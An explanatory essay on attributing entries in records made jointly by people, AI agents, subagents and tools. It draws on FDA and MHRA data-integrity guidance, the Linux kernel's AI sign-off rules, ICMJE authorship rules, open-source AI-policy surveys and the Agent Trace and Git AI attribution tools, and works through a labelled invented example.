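# Attributing Each Entry in Records Made by People, AI Agents, Subagents and Tools

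## What it means to attribute an entry, and why mixed records make it hard

Attributing an entry in a record means showing who or what produced it, and when. Laboratories, drug factories, hospitals and software teams all depend on this, because someone who finds a wrong figure must learn where it came from before judging what else to distrust. An entry is the smallest unit that gets its own attribution, whether a message, a tool result, a claim in a report or a change to a file.

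Until recently, people made most such entries and instruments made the rest. Now AI agents make them too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It can draw up a plan, hand parts of it to other agents, run tests and edit files, and a person may then correct some of the results by hand. This produces a mixed record, one whose entries come from more than one kind of contributor. Often all the entries are under one person's login, and a reviewer can read the whole record without learning whether a person checked a given number.

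### What regulators mean by "attributable"

Some of the most exact definitions come from the agencies that inspect drug makers. They use the acronym ALCOA for the qualities of trustworthy data, and the first letter stands for "attributable". *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on current good manufacturing practice, lists these qualities as "attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate". *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, defines the first more narrowly, as "attributable to the person generating the data". Both documents are guidance for regulated industries, so ordinary software teams don't have to follow them. They are still a good place to start, because FDA wrote its guidance after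 its inspectors found a growing number of violations, some of which led to warning letters, import alerts and consent decrees.

An inspector can learn very little from a number alone. FDA gives the example of "23", which means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. MHRA's example is 3.5, which becomes usable once the record adds sodium chloride, a batch number, the unit, the name J Smith and a date. FDA's list of contextual details includes, as separate items, the user ID of whoever ran the test and the ID of the instrument that acquired the data. MHRA also covers values that no person typed. It says context should let a reader trace data to an individual "or if automatically generated, to the original data source".

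That last clause matters for AI work because it allows the producer to be something other than a person. It easily covers a balance or a pH meter. A language model that reads a log and writes a sentence about it falls somewhere between the analyst and the balance, so applying the clause to it extends what MHRA wrote in 2018, though the extension is fairly natural.

Both agencies also want an audit trail, which FDA defines as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record that lets someone reconstruct how data was created and changed. For a run on a chromatography machine, which separates the components of a sample, the trail should include the user's name, the date and time, the settings and details of any reprocessing, and the firm should document why it reprocessed. MHRA sums this up as "who, what, when and why". It says reviewers of the trail need not check every log-on and keystroke,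 and that their effort should match the risk.

The binding counterpart to this guidance is eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the online text of FDA's regulation on electronic records. It requires time-stamped audit trails and forbids changes that obscure earlier information. Its rules are strictest for electronic signatures, each of which must belong to one individual and never be reused by or reassigned to anyone else. The organisation must verify that individual's identity before assigning the signature. If the signature relies on something like a user ID and password, the organisation must also ensure that nobody else could use it without at least two people working together.

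Attributing an entry does not make it true. MHRA distinguishes data integrity from data quality and warns that controls for integrity do not guarantee quality. ALCOA likewise lists "accurate" and "attributable" as separate criteria. A record can correctly show which contributor wrote a statement, when, and at whose request, even if the statement is false.

### Why one login for several contributors fails

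FDA's objection to shared logins follows from the definition. When several people use one account, the login no longer identifies a unique individual, and the firm cannot show who altered a specification or entered a result. FDA makes an exception for read-only accounts. The exception does not cover a second person's review of a result, because that review is an action and the record has to show who did it.

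MHRA likewise rules out shared logins for systems that generate, amend or store regulated data, and says firms should buy more licences if individual accounts require them. Where a system supports only a single login, MHRA accepts third-party software or a paper log that supplies the missing names, but it expects more review because such arrangements are "vulnerable to non-attributable data changes". It also wants administrators to log in with their own credentials, because otherwise someone with a conflict of interest could make changes that nobody could trace to them.

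An agent that works under its user's login is an odd case for these rules. The same user ID covers the person's edits and the agent's, so the audit trail can no longer be used to reconstruct who made which change, which is its purpose. A literal reader might still find nothing wrong, because the login identifies only one human being. But that reading fails once a colleague edits a file before the account's owner saves it, because two people's work is then recorded under one name.

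European regulators are still working out rules for AI in drug manufacturing. The EU is revising Annex 11 of its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide, which covers computerised systems, and adding an Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. Both drafts came out on 10 July 2025 and the consultation closed on 7 October, according to Neary (2026), in *General Regulatory Update*, a set of slides from the Irish medicines regulator. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an industry conference that by April 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but had not yet reviewed them in detail, while the review of comments on Annex 22 was complete. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) inspectors aim to send final texts of both annexes to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, according to *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*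 (EMA, 2026). Minutes of a June 2026 meeting, published by EMA (2026), list Annex 22 for publication in early 2027, so on that timetable neither text applies yet.

The draft Annex 22 covers only models with frozen parameters that give identical outputs for identical inputs. It excludes generative AI and large language models, which "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (quoted in PharmTech, 2026). They can still be used for non-critical work, where qualified personnel are responsible for confirming their outputs. Many commenters objected to a categorical ban and asked for a risk-based approach. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026) announces a meeting on 30 June and 1 July at which experts were to present evidence on the question.

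Under the exclusion, the hard case for identity, in which a language model produces a critical entry, does not arise. In non-critical work a qualified person is responsible for the output, and in critical work a language model's output should never enter the record. The hard case will arise if EMA relaxes the exclusion.

### Four questions that one name used to answer

When an analyst weighs a sample, writes down the weight and signs the page, her name does a lot of work. An inspector learns from it who produced the figure, who accepted it as good and who answers for it. The instruction came from a written procedure or from a supervisor whom everyone knows. Once agents do part of the work, the answers come apart, and a reviewer has to ask for each entry:

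- Who produced it? This is the contributor that wrote the words, took the measurement or made the change, whether a person, an agent or a tool.
- Who instructed it? This is the person or agent whose request led to the entry.
- Who accepted it? This is whoever had the entry in front of them and let it stand.
- Who answers for it? This is the accountable person, the named human who has to explain the entry and put it right, whether or not they produced it.

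Regulators had already begun to separate these questions. The eCFR text of Part 11 requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, and its examples of a meaning are review, approval, responsibility and authorship. Those examples cover three of the four questions but leave out instruction. Part 11 addresses instruction separately, by requiring firms to have written policies that hold people accountable for "actions initiated under their electronic signatures". On a natural reading of "initiated", someone who signs to start an automated sequence is accountable for what the sequence then does, even though they performed none of it.

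MHRA's rule for scribes is even closer to the situation with agents. A worker in a sterile area may be unable to stop and write, so a second person may keep the record for them. The second person must write while the work is going on, and the record must identify both who did the task and who wrote it down. The worker should countersign afterwards wherever possible. MHRA accepts that this countersignature comes late. This is acceptable because the countersignature only confirms a record made at the time.

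Some rules about AI-assisted work don't address all four questions. The Linux kernel project, for example, lets only humans sign off patches, which establishes who is responsible for the code but gives little information about who wrote it. Whether that is enough depends on what a reviewer later wants to know and how much of the chain between the person and the finished entry anyone recorded.

### Agents, subagents and the software around them

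A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can act only through a harness, the software that sends it prompts, runs the actions it calls for, feeds the results back and writes the log. This loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. One continuous run, including its prompts, messages and actions, is called a session.

A tool is a program that an agent or a person runs, such as a test runner, a search or a code formatter. Tool output and agent text can look alike in a log, but they deserve different kinds of trust. A test runner counts failures by a fixed procedure that a reviewer can repeat, while an agent's sentence about the count may not match it.

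An agent that receives a large task from a person may hand parts of it to other agents. The first agent is then the orchestrating agent, and the agents it starts are subagents. A subagent usually runs in its own session, sometimes on a smaller and cheaper model, works from instructions the orchestrating agent wrote, and sends back a short report.

This makes attribution awkward. The person at the top did not write the subagent's instructions and may never see them. Some harnesses log those instructions in the slot they otherwise use for a human's prompts, so an entry labelled "user" may not have been written by a person. The subagent's report is a summary, often without the material behind it. MHRA warns that summary reports supplied by one company to another are similarly limited and may lack critical supporting data and metadata. It expects the receiving company to evaluate the sender's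 controls before using the contents. An orchestrating agent that pastes a subagent's finding into a document usually hasn't done any comparable evaluation.

### An invented record

The nine entries below are invented but ordinary. Mara looks after a web service and uses AI agents in her work. Tom is her colleague.

| Entry | Contributor | What happens (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Mara | Asks why the service's error rate rose, and wants a fix |
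| E2 | Orchestrating agent | Writes a plan and delegates parts of it |
| E3 | First subagent, on a smaller model | Reads the logs and states that the errors began on 3 March (the log has 30 March) |
| E4 | Test tool | Reports 42 failures in 1,000 requests |
| E5 | Orchestrating agent | Drafts the report, with "4.2%" and the wrong date |
| E6 | Second subagent | Writes 20 lines of code |
| E7 | Formatter, a tool | Rewrites the whitespace of all 20 lines |
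| E8 | Tom | Changes a threshold on line 12 of the code, and rounds "4.2%" to "4%" in the report |
| E9 | Mara | Approves everything and commits it under her own account |

The first subagent introduced the wrong date in E3 while following an instruction from the orchestrating agent, which was carrying out Mara's request. E3 is in effect a manual transcription from the log, and MHRA expects a second person or a validated system to verify such transcriptions. Nobody verified this one. The orchestrating agent accepted the date by copying it into E5, where it reads like that agent's own finding. Tom then changed a percentage in the same report. It is unclear whether he accepted the date by leaving it alone, since editing one figure is weak evidence that he read the sentence next to it. Mara accepted the date in E9 along with everything else.

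The test tool produced the count behind the percentage, the orchestrating agent converted 42 in 1,000 to 4.2%, and Tom rounded that to 4%. Each step is defensible, and the figure in the final report has three contributors. For a change like Tom's in a regulated record, MHRA would want the earlier value kept, along with his name, the time and the reason. The reason might matter here because rounding for readability is harmless, but rounding to get under an agreed limit would not be, and the reported figure would be the same in both cases.

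Line 12 of the code is harder to attribute. The second subagent wrote it, the formatter rewrote its whitespace and Tom changed the number in it. A reviewer who wants to know why the line exists should check the second subagent's instructions, and one who wants to know why the threshold has its present value should ask Tom. The formatter changed all 20 lines, but its changes don't help a reviewer understand any of them. A formatter often runs because of a project setting, in which case whoever made that setting instructed E7, possibly long before Mara asked her question.

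### What an ordinary Git history keeps

Git, the version-control system most software teams use, stores a project's history as commits. Each commit is a saved snapshot of the project's files with a message. It also records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history, with a time for each. When Mara commits in the ordinary way, both fields hold her name and the same time, so Git records this whole episode under one author and one time.

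The commit contains the finished report and the 20 finished lines. It omits entries E1 to E4, which were messages and tool output in various sessions and never became files in the project. The harness may have its own log on Mara's machine, but an ordinary commit contains no pointer to it. The commit also omits the intermediate versions: the "4.2%", the threshold that the second subagent chose, and the code before the formatter ran. The command `git blame` lists the last commit to change each line of a file. For these files, it would show Mara and the time of E9 on every line.

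Laboratory regulators warn against saving work this way. FDA expects a firm to save chromatography data after each step or injection, not all at once at the end of a set. MHRA points out that the username, date and time reach the audit trail only when the user saves, so it advises against combining several operations into one transaction. Mara's commit combines the work of two subagents, an orchestrating agent, a formatter and a colleague. FDA also doesn't accept an analyst writing data on loose paper and throwing the paper away after copying the data into a notebook. A session log that the harness deletes after the commit is similar.

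Smaller commits would have helped. If Tom had committed E8 himself, line 12 and the "4%" would carry his name, and the previous commit would preserve the earlier values. Separate commits for E6 and E7 would have kept the subagent's code apart from the formatter's rewriting. But they would not have shown that a subagent wrote the code, because an agent's commits carry whatever name its user or harness has configured, which could well be Mara's.

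We can answer only one of the four questions with any confidence from this history, which is that Mara accepted the work. A single commit cannot show whether she checked the date against the log, skimmed the report or looked only at the code. A reader may infer that she is also responsible for the work, and that is sound in a team where whoever commits a change is responsible for it. But Git has no standard field for what a name means, whereas Part 11 would require the record to show whether the signer was writing, reviewing or approving. The history does not show who gave the instructions.

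The history is misleading about who produced the entries, which is worse than leaving the author field empty. The field names Mara, who wrote none of the report's text and none of the code. If a reviewer finds the wrong date some months later, the history will lead to her. She can correct the date, but to find out that a subagent misread a log, she would need to know that there had been a subagent and have the session logs, if they still exist.

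## The view that one accountable person is enough

Mara's commit gives a reviewer one name for nine entries. Some people think that is enough, as long as the name belongs to a person who has reviewed the work and a plain mark shows that AI contributed. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, follow roughly this rule, and so does an international committee of medical journal editors.

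### Why the name has to be a person's

The first argument for the rule is that people can be punished when something goes wrong. Open-source maintainers ban contributors who keep sending careless work, and employers discipline staff. Nobody can do this to a program. A company can switch an agent off, but that hurts the people who were using it. According to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), the World Association of Medical Editors concluded in January 2023 that AI cannot be an author, partly because it is not "a legal entity to which recourse can be taken".

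Licensing also requires someone who can make a promise, because anyone who contributes code to an open-source project has to promise that they have the right to contribute it. COPE notes in its position statement that AI tools, as non-legal entities, cannot manage copyright and licence agreements.

Software cannot explain itself, though this is less obvious because an agent will produce an explanation whenever somebody asks for one. The subagent that wrote E3 finished its session when it sent back its report. A new session of the same model would not remember reading the log, so without the old session's records it could only guess why the date was wrong. Mara will still be there in six months, and she has a reason to be careful now because she will have to explain any errors then.

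The rule is also easy to follow. It adds a line or two to a commit, needs no special software, and works the same way no matter how many subagents an orchestrating agent started.

### The Developer Certificate of Origin

The kernel's developers were putting people's names on changes long before AI agents existed. In the early 2000s, the company SCO Group claimed in litigation that the kernel contained its code without permission. The maintainers responded with a short text that every contributor must certify, now known as the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, they wanted to make explicit the trust among contributors that each had the right to submit their work, and to keep a documented chain of who submitted which patches (proposed changes to the code).

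Someone who certifies the DCO states that at least one of these is true:

- They created the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.
- It builds on earlier work whose licence, to the best of their knowledge, allows them to submit it.
- Another person who had made the same certification gave it to them directly, and they have not modified it.

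Contributors also accept that the record of the contribution, including their name, will stay public indefinitely. To certify all this, a contributor adds a trailer, which is a labelled line at the end of the commit message. It begins "Signed-off-by:" and gives their name and email address. The kernel accepts contributions only under a known identity.

The DCO is a one-way statement by the contributor, not a contract or a licence, and the contributor need not specify which of its three options applies. A sign-off does not promise that the code works or prove that the signer wrote it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, a signer either helped to develop the patch or handled it on its way to the maintainers. The first sign-off indicates the main author, and the last must belong to whoever submits the patch, so a kernel patch can carry several names in order.

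Code from an agent fits this text awkwardly. Mara could not use the third option for the second subagent's 20 lines, because it requires another person to have certified them. She would have to claim that she created the code in part, or that it builds on work with a suitable licence. Either way, she would vouch for code whose sources she cannot fully know, since a language model sometimes reproduces passages of its training data almost word for word.

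### The kernel's rule for coding assistants

At a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025, the developer Sasha Levin pressed for a written position on AI. The maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting document shipped with Linux 7.0.

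The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add "Signed-off-by" lines because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. This goes beyond the DCO, which concerns the right to submit and never mentions review. AI use is marked with a separate trailer, "Assisted-by:", which originally named the agent and the model version, though a patch posted in July (Corbet 2026, *coding-assistants*) reduced it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). A later copy of the kernel documentation adds steps for AI assistants that look for bugs, including that the assistant "must never send anything itself".

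A companion text, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, applies when a tool, rather than anyone in the sign-off chain, wrote a meaningful amount of a contribution. It does not cover spelling fixes, renamed variables or reformatting. Contributors must understand and be able to defend what they submit, and maintainers may reject work from anyone who cannot. Maintainers may also treat AI-assisted work like any other, ask for extra testing, or review it at a lower priority.

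### The same rule in medical journals

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) reached a similar position by starting from authorship, which confers credit as well as responsibility. The ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted it or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

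The ICMJE requires authors who use AI to disclose it in both the cover letter and the paper when they submit. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgements, while the use of AI to collect data, analyse it or make figures belongs in the methods section. Readers can therefore see what AI did, which the kernel's bare trailer doesn't show.

The ICMJE expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under the current text, *Use of AI by Authors*, failure to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances, and authors may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. A similar rule would have helped Mara's team. The orchestrating agent took its date from a subagent's statement about the log, and if it had been required to cite the log itself, it would have had to open it.

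### How common these rules are

Popular open-source projects have been writing AI policies quickly. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks) that met a minimum level of activity. They found AI policies for contributors in 245 of them and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. The three classified the policies by hand. To test their consistency, two of them separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements.

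| What the policy asks about disclosing AI use | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors must disclose it | 137 | 48.8% |
| No guidance | 131 | 46.6% |
| Contributors explicitly need not disclose it | 13 | 4.6% |

The percentages apply only to projects that have a policy. Even if all 137 disclosure rules came from the original 2,000 repositories, fewer than 7% of those repositories would have one. The search relied on keywords in particular files, so it probably missed some policies. The researchers also warn against extending the results to closed-source projects, where teams like Mara's often work. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found a disclosure rule in 60 of 118 policies, or 51%. It drew on 1,000 popular repositories chosen in the same way, so it is weak independent support.

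Rules about human involvement and accountability are at least as common as rules about disclosure. In the larger study, 189 policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding and testing the work. Some of these are also among the 122 (43.4%) that make the contributor accountable, and no policy exempts contributors from accountability. Only 42 (14.9%) forbid AI-generated code altogether.

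The policies differ in what they require people to disclose. Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements about content, with some policies containing more than one. Of these, 56 were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the name of the agent, 16 for the extent of its use and 9 for the model version. The remaining one concerned the AI-generated code itself. Policies that specify where to put the disclosure usually name the description of the pull request, the page on which a contributor proposes a change for review. It accounts for 68 of the 105 locations named, and the commit message accounts for 28. Reviewers see the description when they review the change, but it normally stays on the hosting site and does not enter the Git history.

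Many policies require disclosure only for "significant" or "substantial" use of AI and leave contributors to decide what that means. Godot, a game engine, has a more precise policy. Its maintainers presume that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial, so the second subagent's 20 lines would be over the threshold.

Some projects hold a person accountable for each contribution but do not require a record of AI use. The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, tell contributors to delete any trailer that credits a language model as co-author and to "take full ownership of every line". Hora and Robbes report that ClickHouse, a database project, treats AI as an ordinary developer's tool, like a keyboard, so contributors may mention it or not. This position is consistent, because if a person really does answer for every line, marking AI use adds no accountability and only helps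 reviewers decide where to look harder.

### Mara answers for all nine entries

If Mara's team adopted the kernel's rule, her commit message would end with two extra lines (invented, like the rest of the record):

```
Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Mara <mara@example.org>
```

Mara would then be accountable for the subagent's date, the agent's percentage, the generated code and Tom's changes. Entries E1 to E4 never enter the commit, but she answers for them through the report and code that came from them. When a colleague finds the wrong date, she has to find out what happened, correct the report and warn anyone who relied on it, and she can't pass the question to the subagent.

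These lines improve on the ordinary Git history, where the author field named Mara as if she had written everything. Under the kernel's rule, her sign-off has a defined meaning, and the other trailer shows that a language model helped. The reader now knows who answers for the work and who accepted it, but still doesn't know who produced each entry, only that it may not have been a person.

### She cannot have checked everything

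A reviewer can test 20 lines of code, but Mara can't catch the wrong date by rereading the report, because the sentence reads equally well with 3 March or 30 March. She would have to open the log and repeat the subagent's work. If she did that for every claim, she would have gained little by delegating.

Defenders of the rule can answer that accountability never required checking everything. Under the ICMJE criteria, an author agrees to make sure that somebody looks into any doubt about the work's accuracy or integrity and settles it, whichever part it concerns. That is a duty to act when someone raises a question, and Mara can accept it for entries she has never seen. Authors of large medical studies already accept it for measurements their colleagues took.

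The kernel's developers are stricter and expect the submitter to review all the AI-generated code. They say anyone who cannot keep up should submit less. Requiring a named person to answer for the code therefore limits how much people submit, which is a large part of its appeal to maintainers with too many patches to read. But a sign-off doesn't show how much of the code the submitter reviewed, if any. It's FOSS reports that Levin promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it.

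A note about what nobody checked would help. The later copy of the Linux kernel documentation tells an AI assistant that hunts for bugs to state when it could not build or test a fix. Mara could similarly write "dates not checked against the log". Without such a note, her name shows who must deal with the error but is poor evidence that the date is right.

### One name hides Tom's edit

Tom changed the threshold on line 12, and Mara's sign-off does not reveal it. If the new threshold causes an outage, she will have to explain a number that she did not choose. The kernel's developers met this problem years ago, when maintainers adjusted other people's patches before merging them. The advice in the Linux kernel documentation's *Modifying Patches* calls it "very impolite" to alter a submitter's code and "make him endorse your bugs". It recommends that the person who makes the change add a short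 note in square brackets with their name, followed by their own sign-off. Tom's would read something like this:

```
[tom@example.org: changed threshold on line 12; rounded 4.2% to 4%]
Signed-off-by: Tom <tom@example.org>
```

He could also be listed as a co-author with the kernel's "Co-developed-by" trailer, which is for people who work on a patch together. The ICMJE similarly expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts.

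Both institutions want every person with a real part in the work to be named, and at least one of them to answer for the whole. This meets the objection about Tom and adds one or two lines. But the bracketed note is voluntary, and it depends on Tom remembering a two-character edit.

### One name gives no route back to E3

A reviewer who finds the wrong date will want to know what else to distrust. The first subagent read the logs, so anything else it stated about them is now suspect, but the test tool's count of 42 failures is not. If the record names only Mara, the reviewer can't tell which entries came from which source. The kernel's "Fixes:" trailer identifies the earlier commit that introduced a bug, but here it would lead back to Mara's single commit, which contains all the entries.

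One reply is that reviewers judge the work itself, and a fault in the code needs the same repair whoever wrote it. The kernel developer Jakub Kicinski made a similar argument when the community first debated disclosure, saying that information about tools was "only relevant during the review", according to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development. This is fairly convincing for code, which a later reader can run and test. It is less convincing for the report, because testing the sentence about 3 March will not reveal that it came from a misread log.

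Another reply is that reviewers can trace an entry through Mara, and that the rule only obliges her to keep good notes. The kernel's companion guidelines go some way towards this by suggesting that contributors list the tools they used, include the prompts or summarise a longer session, and identify which portions the tools affected. If Mara wrote that agents had read the logs and drafted the report, a reviewer would know to check the date against the log. The reviewer still would not know that a subagent on a smaller model had read the log, and Mara may not know that either, because the orchestrating agent chose to delegate.

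The maintainers created the sign-off to document how a patch reached the kernel, and it does this well as long as each step is one person passing work to another. Agents cannot sign, so the chain of names in Mara's record begins with her, after the mistake was already in the report.

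## The view that every line or passage should carry its producer

Mara's sign-off covers all 20 lines of code and every sentence of the report equally. But people rarely question a whole commit. They read changes line by line, and months later they ask why a particular line or figure is there. Several makers of coding tools therefore want the record to show whether an agent or a person produced each line.

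Software teams already use `git blame` to see which commit last changed a line. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, points out that the command can't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

### What labelled lines are good for

Labels can help a reviewer decide where to look. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) reports interviews with eight developers who use AI assistants. One said that seeing the AI history during review showed "which sections to look at more". Another didn't care where code came from if it "works and it looks good". The sample was only eight people, all in their twenties, so it can't show how common either view is. The developers agreed more closely about their own work, where they struggled to tell what they had typed from what the assistant had added. One found it "annoying" when new AI code landed among their uncommitted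 edits, which is roughly what happened to Mara's files.

AI code seems to go wrong in different ways from human code, at least at one large company, which weakens the case for not caring who wrote a line. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-generated and human-written C++ that developers at Google submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Relative to the amount of code, automated checkers raised 1.39 times as many warnings about needless copying and memory allocation in the AI code, but slightly fewer about correctness and safety (0.94 times). A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a line could therefore look harder for wasteful copying without becoming more suspicious of everything else. Reviewers also opened 1.92 times as many threads that blocked submission on AI-generated changes, but this figure isn't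 adjusted for size, and the median AI change touched 89 lines, compared with 33 for a human one.

Labels would also let a reviewer trace a line back to its source, which Mara's sign-off does not. If line 7 of the subagent's code turns out to rest on a misreading of a configuration file, the reviewer could use the labels to find every other line from the same session.

People are unlikely to keep writing such labels by hand. One of the interviewed developers tried to commit after each change the model made, but found it "annoying" and often forgot. In the designs below, software that runs alongside the agent therefore does the labelling.

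### Agent Trace, a common format for labels

One format for these labels is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of an AI code editor. It defines what a label contains but not where a tool should store it. It excludes legal ownership, training data and any judgement of code quality. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post from another maker of coding agents, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the format's supporters. In April Thoughtworks saw early adoption in the coding agents Cline and OpenCode, and advised teams to assess tools that use the format. Cursor still lists it as version 0.1.0, open for comments.

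The basic unit is a trace record, which can cover several files:

| Part of the record | Required? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Version, ID, timestamp | Yes | The version of the format, a unique identifier, and when the software recorded the trace |
| Version control | No | The system (Git or one of three others) and the commit or other revision |
| Tool | No | The name and version of the program that generated the trace |
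| Files | Yes | For each file, its path and the conversations that contributed to it |
| Conversation | At least one range | A link to the conversation, its contributor, the line ranges it produced, and links to related material |
| Range | First and last line | Optionally, a hash of the text and a contributor that overrides the conversation's |
| Metadata | No | Anything else a vendor wants to add |

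The contributor has a type, which is one of four:

- `human`: a person wrote the code directly.
- `ai`: an AI generated it.
- `mixed`: a person edited AI output, or an AI edited a person's code.
- `unknown`: nobody can determine the origin.

The option to mark a contributor as unknown is useful because a tool that has lost track of who produced a passage would otherwise have to record a guess. An AI contributor can also have a model identifier, written as `provider/model`.

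Very little of this is required. Cursor's smallest valid example has a file, the type `ai` and lines 1 to 50, with no model, commit or conversation. The schema also allows a conversation without a contributor, which would reduce the record to a list of line numbers. The draft's schema expects a two-part version number such as 1.0, so the draft's own complete examples, marked 0.1.0, would fail validation.

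### From a line back to its trace

To find out who produced a line, a reader follows three steps:

1. Run `git blame` to find the commit that last touched the line.
2. Find the trace for that commit and file.
3. Find the range that contains the line.

Suppose that six months later a colleague asks about line 12, which is now line 42 because other people have added 30 lines above it. The trace still uses the line numbers from the recorded commit. `git blame -n` shows the line's old number, so the colleague can look up line 12 in the trace and find a contributor and possibly a link to the conversation.

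Cognition argues that this link to the conversation is the valuable part. The conversation holds the prompts and reasoning behind a change, and it is usually too long to store beside the code. Keeping only its address in the trace also helps keep personal information out. But the conversation is usually stored on a company's server, and if the company deletes it or restricts access, the reader can see only the contributor's type and perhaps a model identifier.

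The lookup can also fail at the first step. If somebody later reformats the whole project in one commit, `git blame` returns that commit, which may have no trace. The reader can tell Git to ignore whitespace changes or skip particular commits, but has to know that this is necessary.

Another difficulty is that Git computes a commit's identifier from the commit's contents. A trace that includes the identifier therefore can't be inside the commit it describes, so a tool has to store it elsewhere and keep the two connected. Rebasing, which replays commits on top of newer work, gives each one a new identifier, while the old trace still points to the old commit. Cursor leaves the handling of rebases and merges to whoever implements the format. Jujutsu, another version-control system that Agent Trace supports, avoids part of the problem because its change identifiers stay the same through a rebase.

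### What the contributor field leaves out

The format has no field for the person's name. A `human` range records only that a person typed the text, so the reader has to take the name from the commit. If a trace correctly marked Tom's edit as `human`, anyone reading it with the Git history would conclude that Mara made the edit.

The format has no field for the subagent either. A range can override its conversation's contributor, which Cursor says is for handoffs between agents. If the subagent ran on a different model from the orchestrating agent, the override would show the subagent's model identifier, but if both ran on the same model, it would match the default and wouldn't distinguish them. A tool could give each subagent its own conversation and link, but the format doesn't require this.

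A conversation can link to a prompt, but no field shows whether Mara or the orchestrating agent wrote it. Recording delegation between agents takes more than a label on each line, as the next section explains.

Each record also has only one timestamp, which gives the time of recording, so lines written in the morning and lines corrected in the afternoon can share it. Vendors may add anything to the metadata, including names and times, but another company's tool would not be built to read them.

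The optional hash is a fingerprint of the text in a range. If someone moves the lines to another file, a tool can recompute the hash and recognise them. The hash doesn't protect against tampering, because anyone who changes the text can replace the hash too. Cursor's example also uses Murmur3, a fast hash function that wasn't designed to resist attack. The example's hash has 32 bits, which allows only about 4.3 billion values, so a laptop could find a different text with the same hash. Even a small edit breaks the match, so if the format stored one hash for all 20 lines, Tom's change to one number would stop a tool from using it to recognise the other 19.

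### Git AI, which records labels as the work happens

Agent Trace doesn't specify how a tool should determine who wrote what. Git AI, an open-source Git extension that many teams can install today, relies on the agent's own harness to report each edit. It doesn't try to detect AI code from its style, an approach its developers call an "anti-pattern". Thoughtworks counts Git AI among the implementations of Agent Trace, although it has its own storage format.

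Git AI attaches hooks to each supported agent. These are commands that the harness runs automatically before and after a tool call. When an agent edits a file or runs a shell command, Git AI saves a checkpoint, compares it with the previous one and attributes the difference to the agent. If a person edits the file between two agent runs, no agent reports those changes, so Git AI marks them as human. Tracking shell commands matters because agents often create files by running a program. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, if an agent runs a command that generates a database script, Git AI traces the script's lines to that session and command.

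The checkpoints stay in a hidden folder on the developer's machine until someone commits. Git AI then combines them into an authorship log and attaches it to the commit as a Git note, which is text that Git stores beside a commit without changing it. The log lists each file, the agent sessions that contributed to it and the line ranges each session wrote. In Git AI's example, one session wrote lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file, and another wrote lines 9 and 22–30. For each session, the log also gives the agent, the model, a human author and a link to the full conversation.

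Git AI's record of the human author is an advantage over Agent Trace. Its early logs connected a line only to a session, but newer ones connect it to the exact tool call that produced it. For Anthropic's Claude, Git AI also collects the transcripts of subagents and links them to the parent session. Mara could therefore trace a line of code to the subagent that wrote it, and then to the agent that started that subagent.

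Git files notes under the commit's identifier, which changes in a rebase, a problem that Agent Trace leaves to others. Git AI detects operations that rewrite history and updates the notes, usually within 5 to 100 milliseconds. After a rebase, it copies the labels onto the new commits, and when someone squashes several commits into one, it merges their labels. It also sends the notes along when a developer pushes work to a shared server.

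### Where Git AI has lost or misplaced labels

Git AI's acknowledged gaps include `git mv`, which renames a file, `git filter-branch`, which rewrites a project's history in bulk, and `git replace`, which substitutes one object for another. Merges made through a hosting site's web page need separate treatment because they don't happen on a machine where Git AI is running.

The changelog is more informative, because it describes what went wrong in real use before the developers fixed it:

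| What happened | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Copilot's and Codex's harnesses changed their tool names, and Cursor added a new editing tool | Git AI silently failed to track those agents' edits |
| Some lines lay in the gaps between two AI edits | Git AI counted them as human |
| Someone squashed commits, rebased them, or merged work from a copy of the project | Some notes disappeared or gave the wrong attribution |
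| A project mixed Windows and Unix line endings | Comparisons came out inflated or empty |
| An old prompt was still in storage | A commit written only by people picked up a leftover AI entry |
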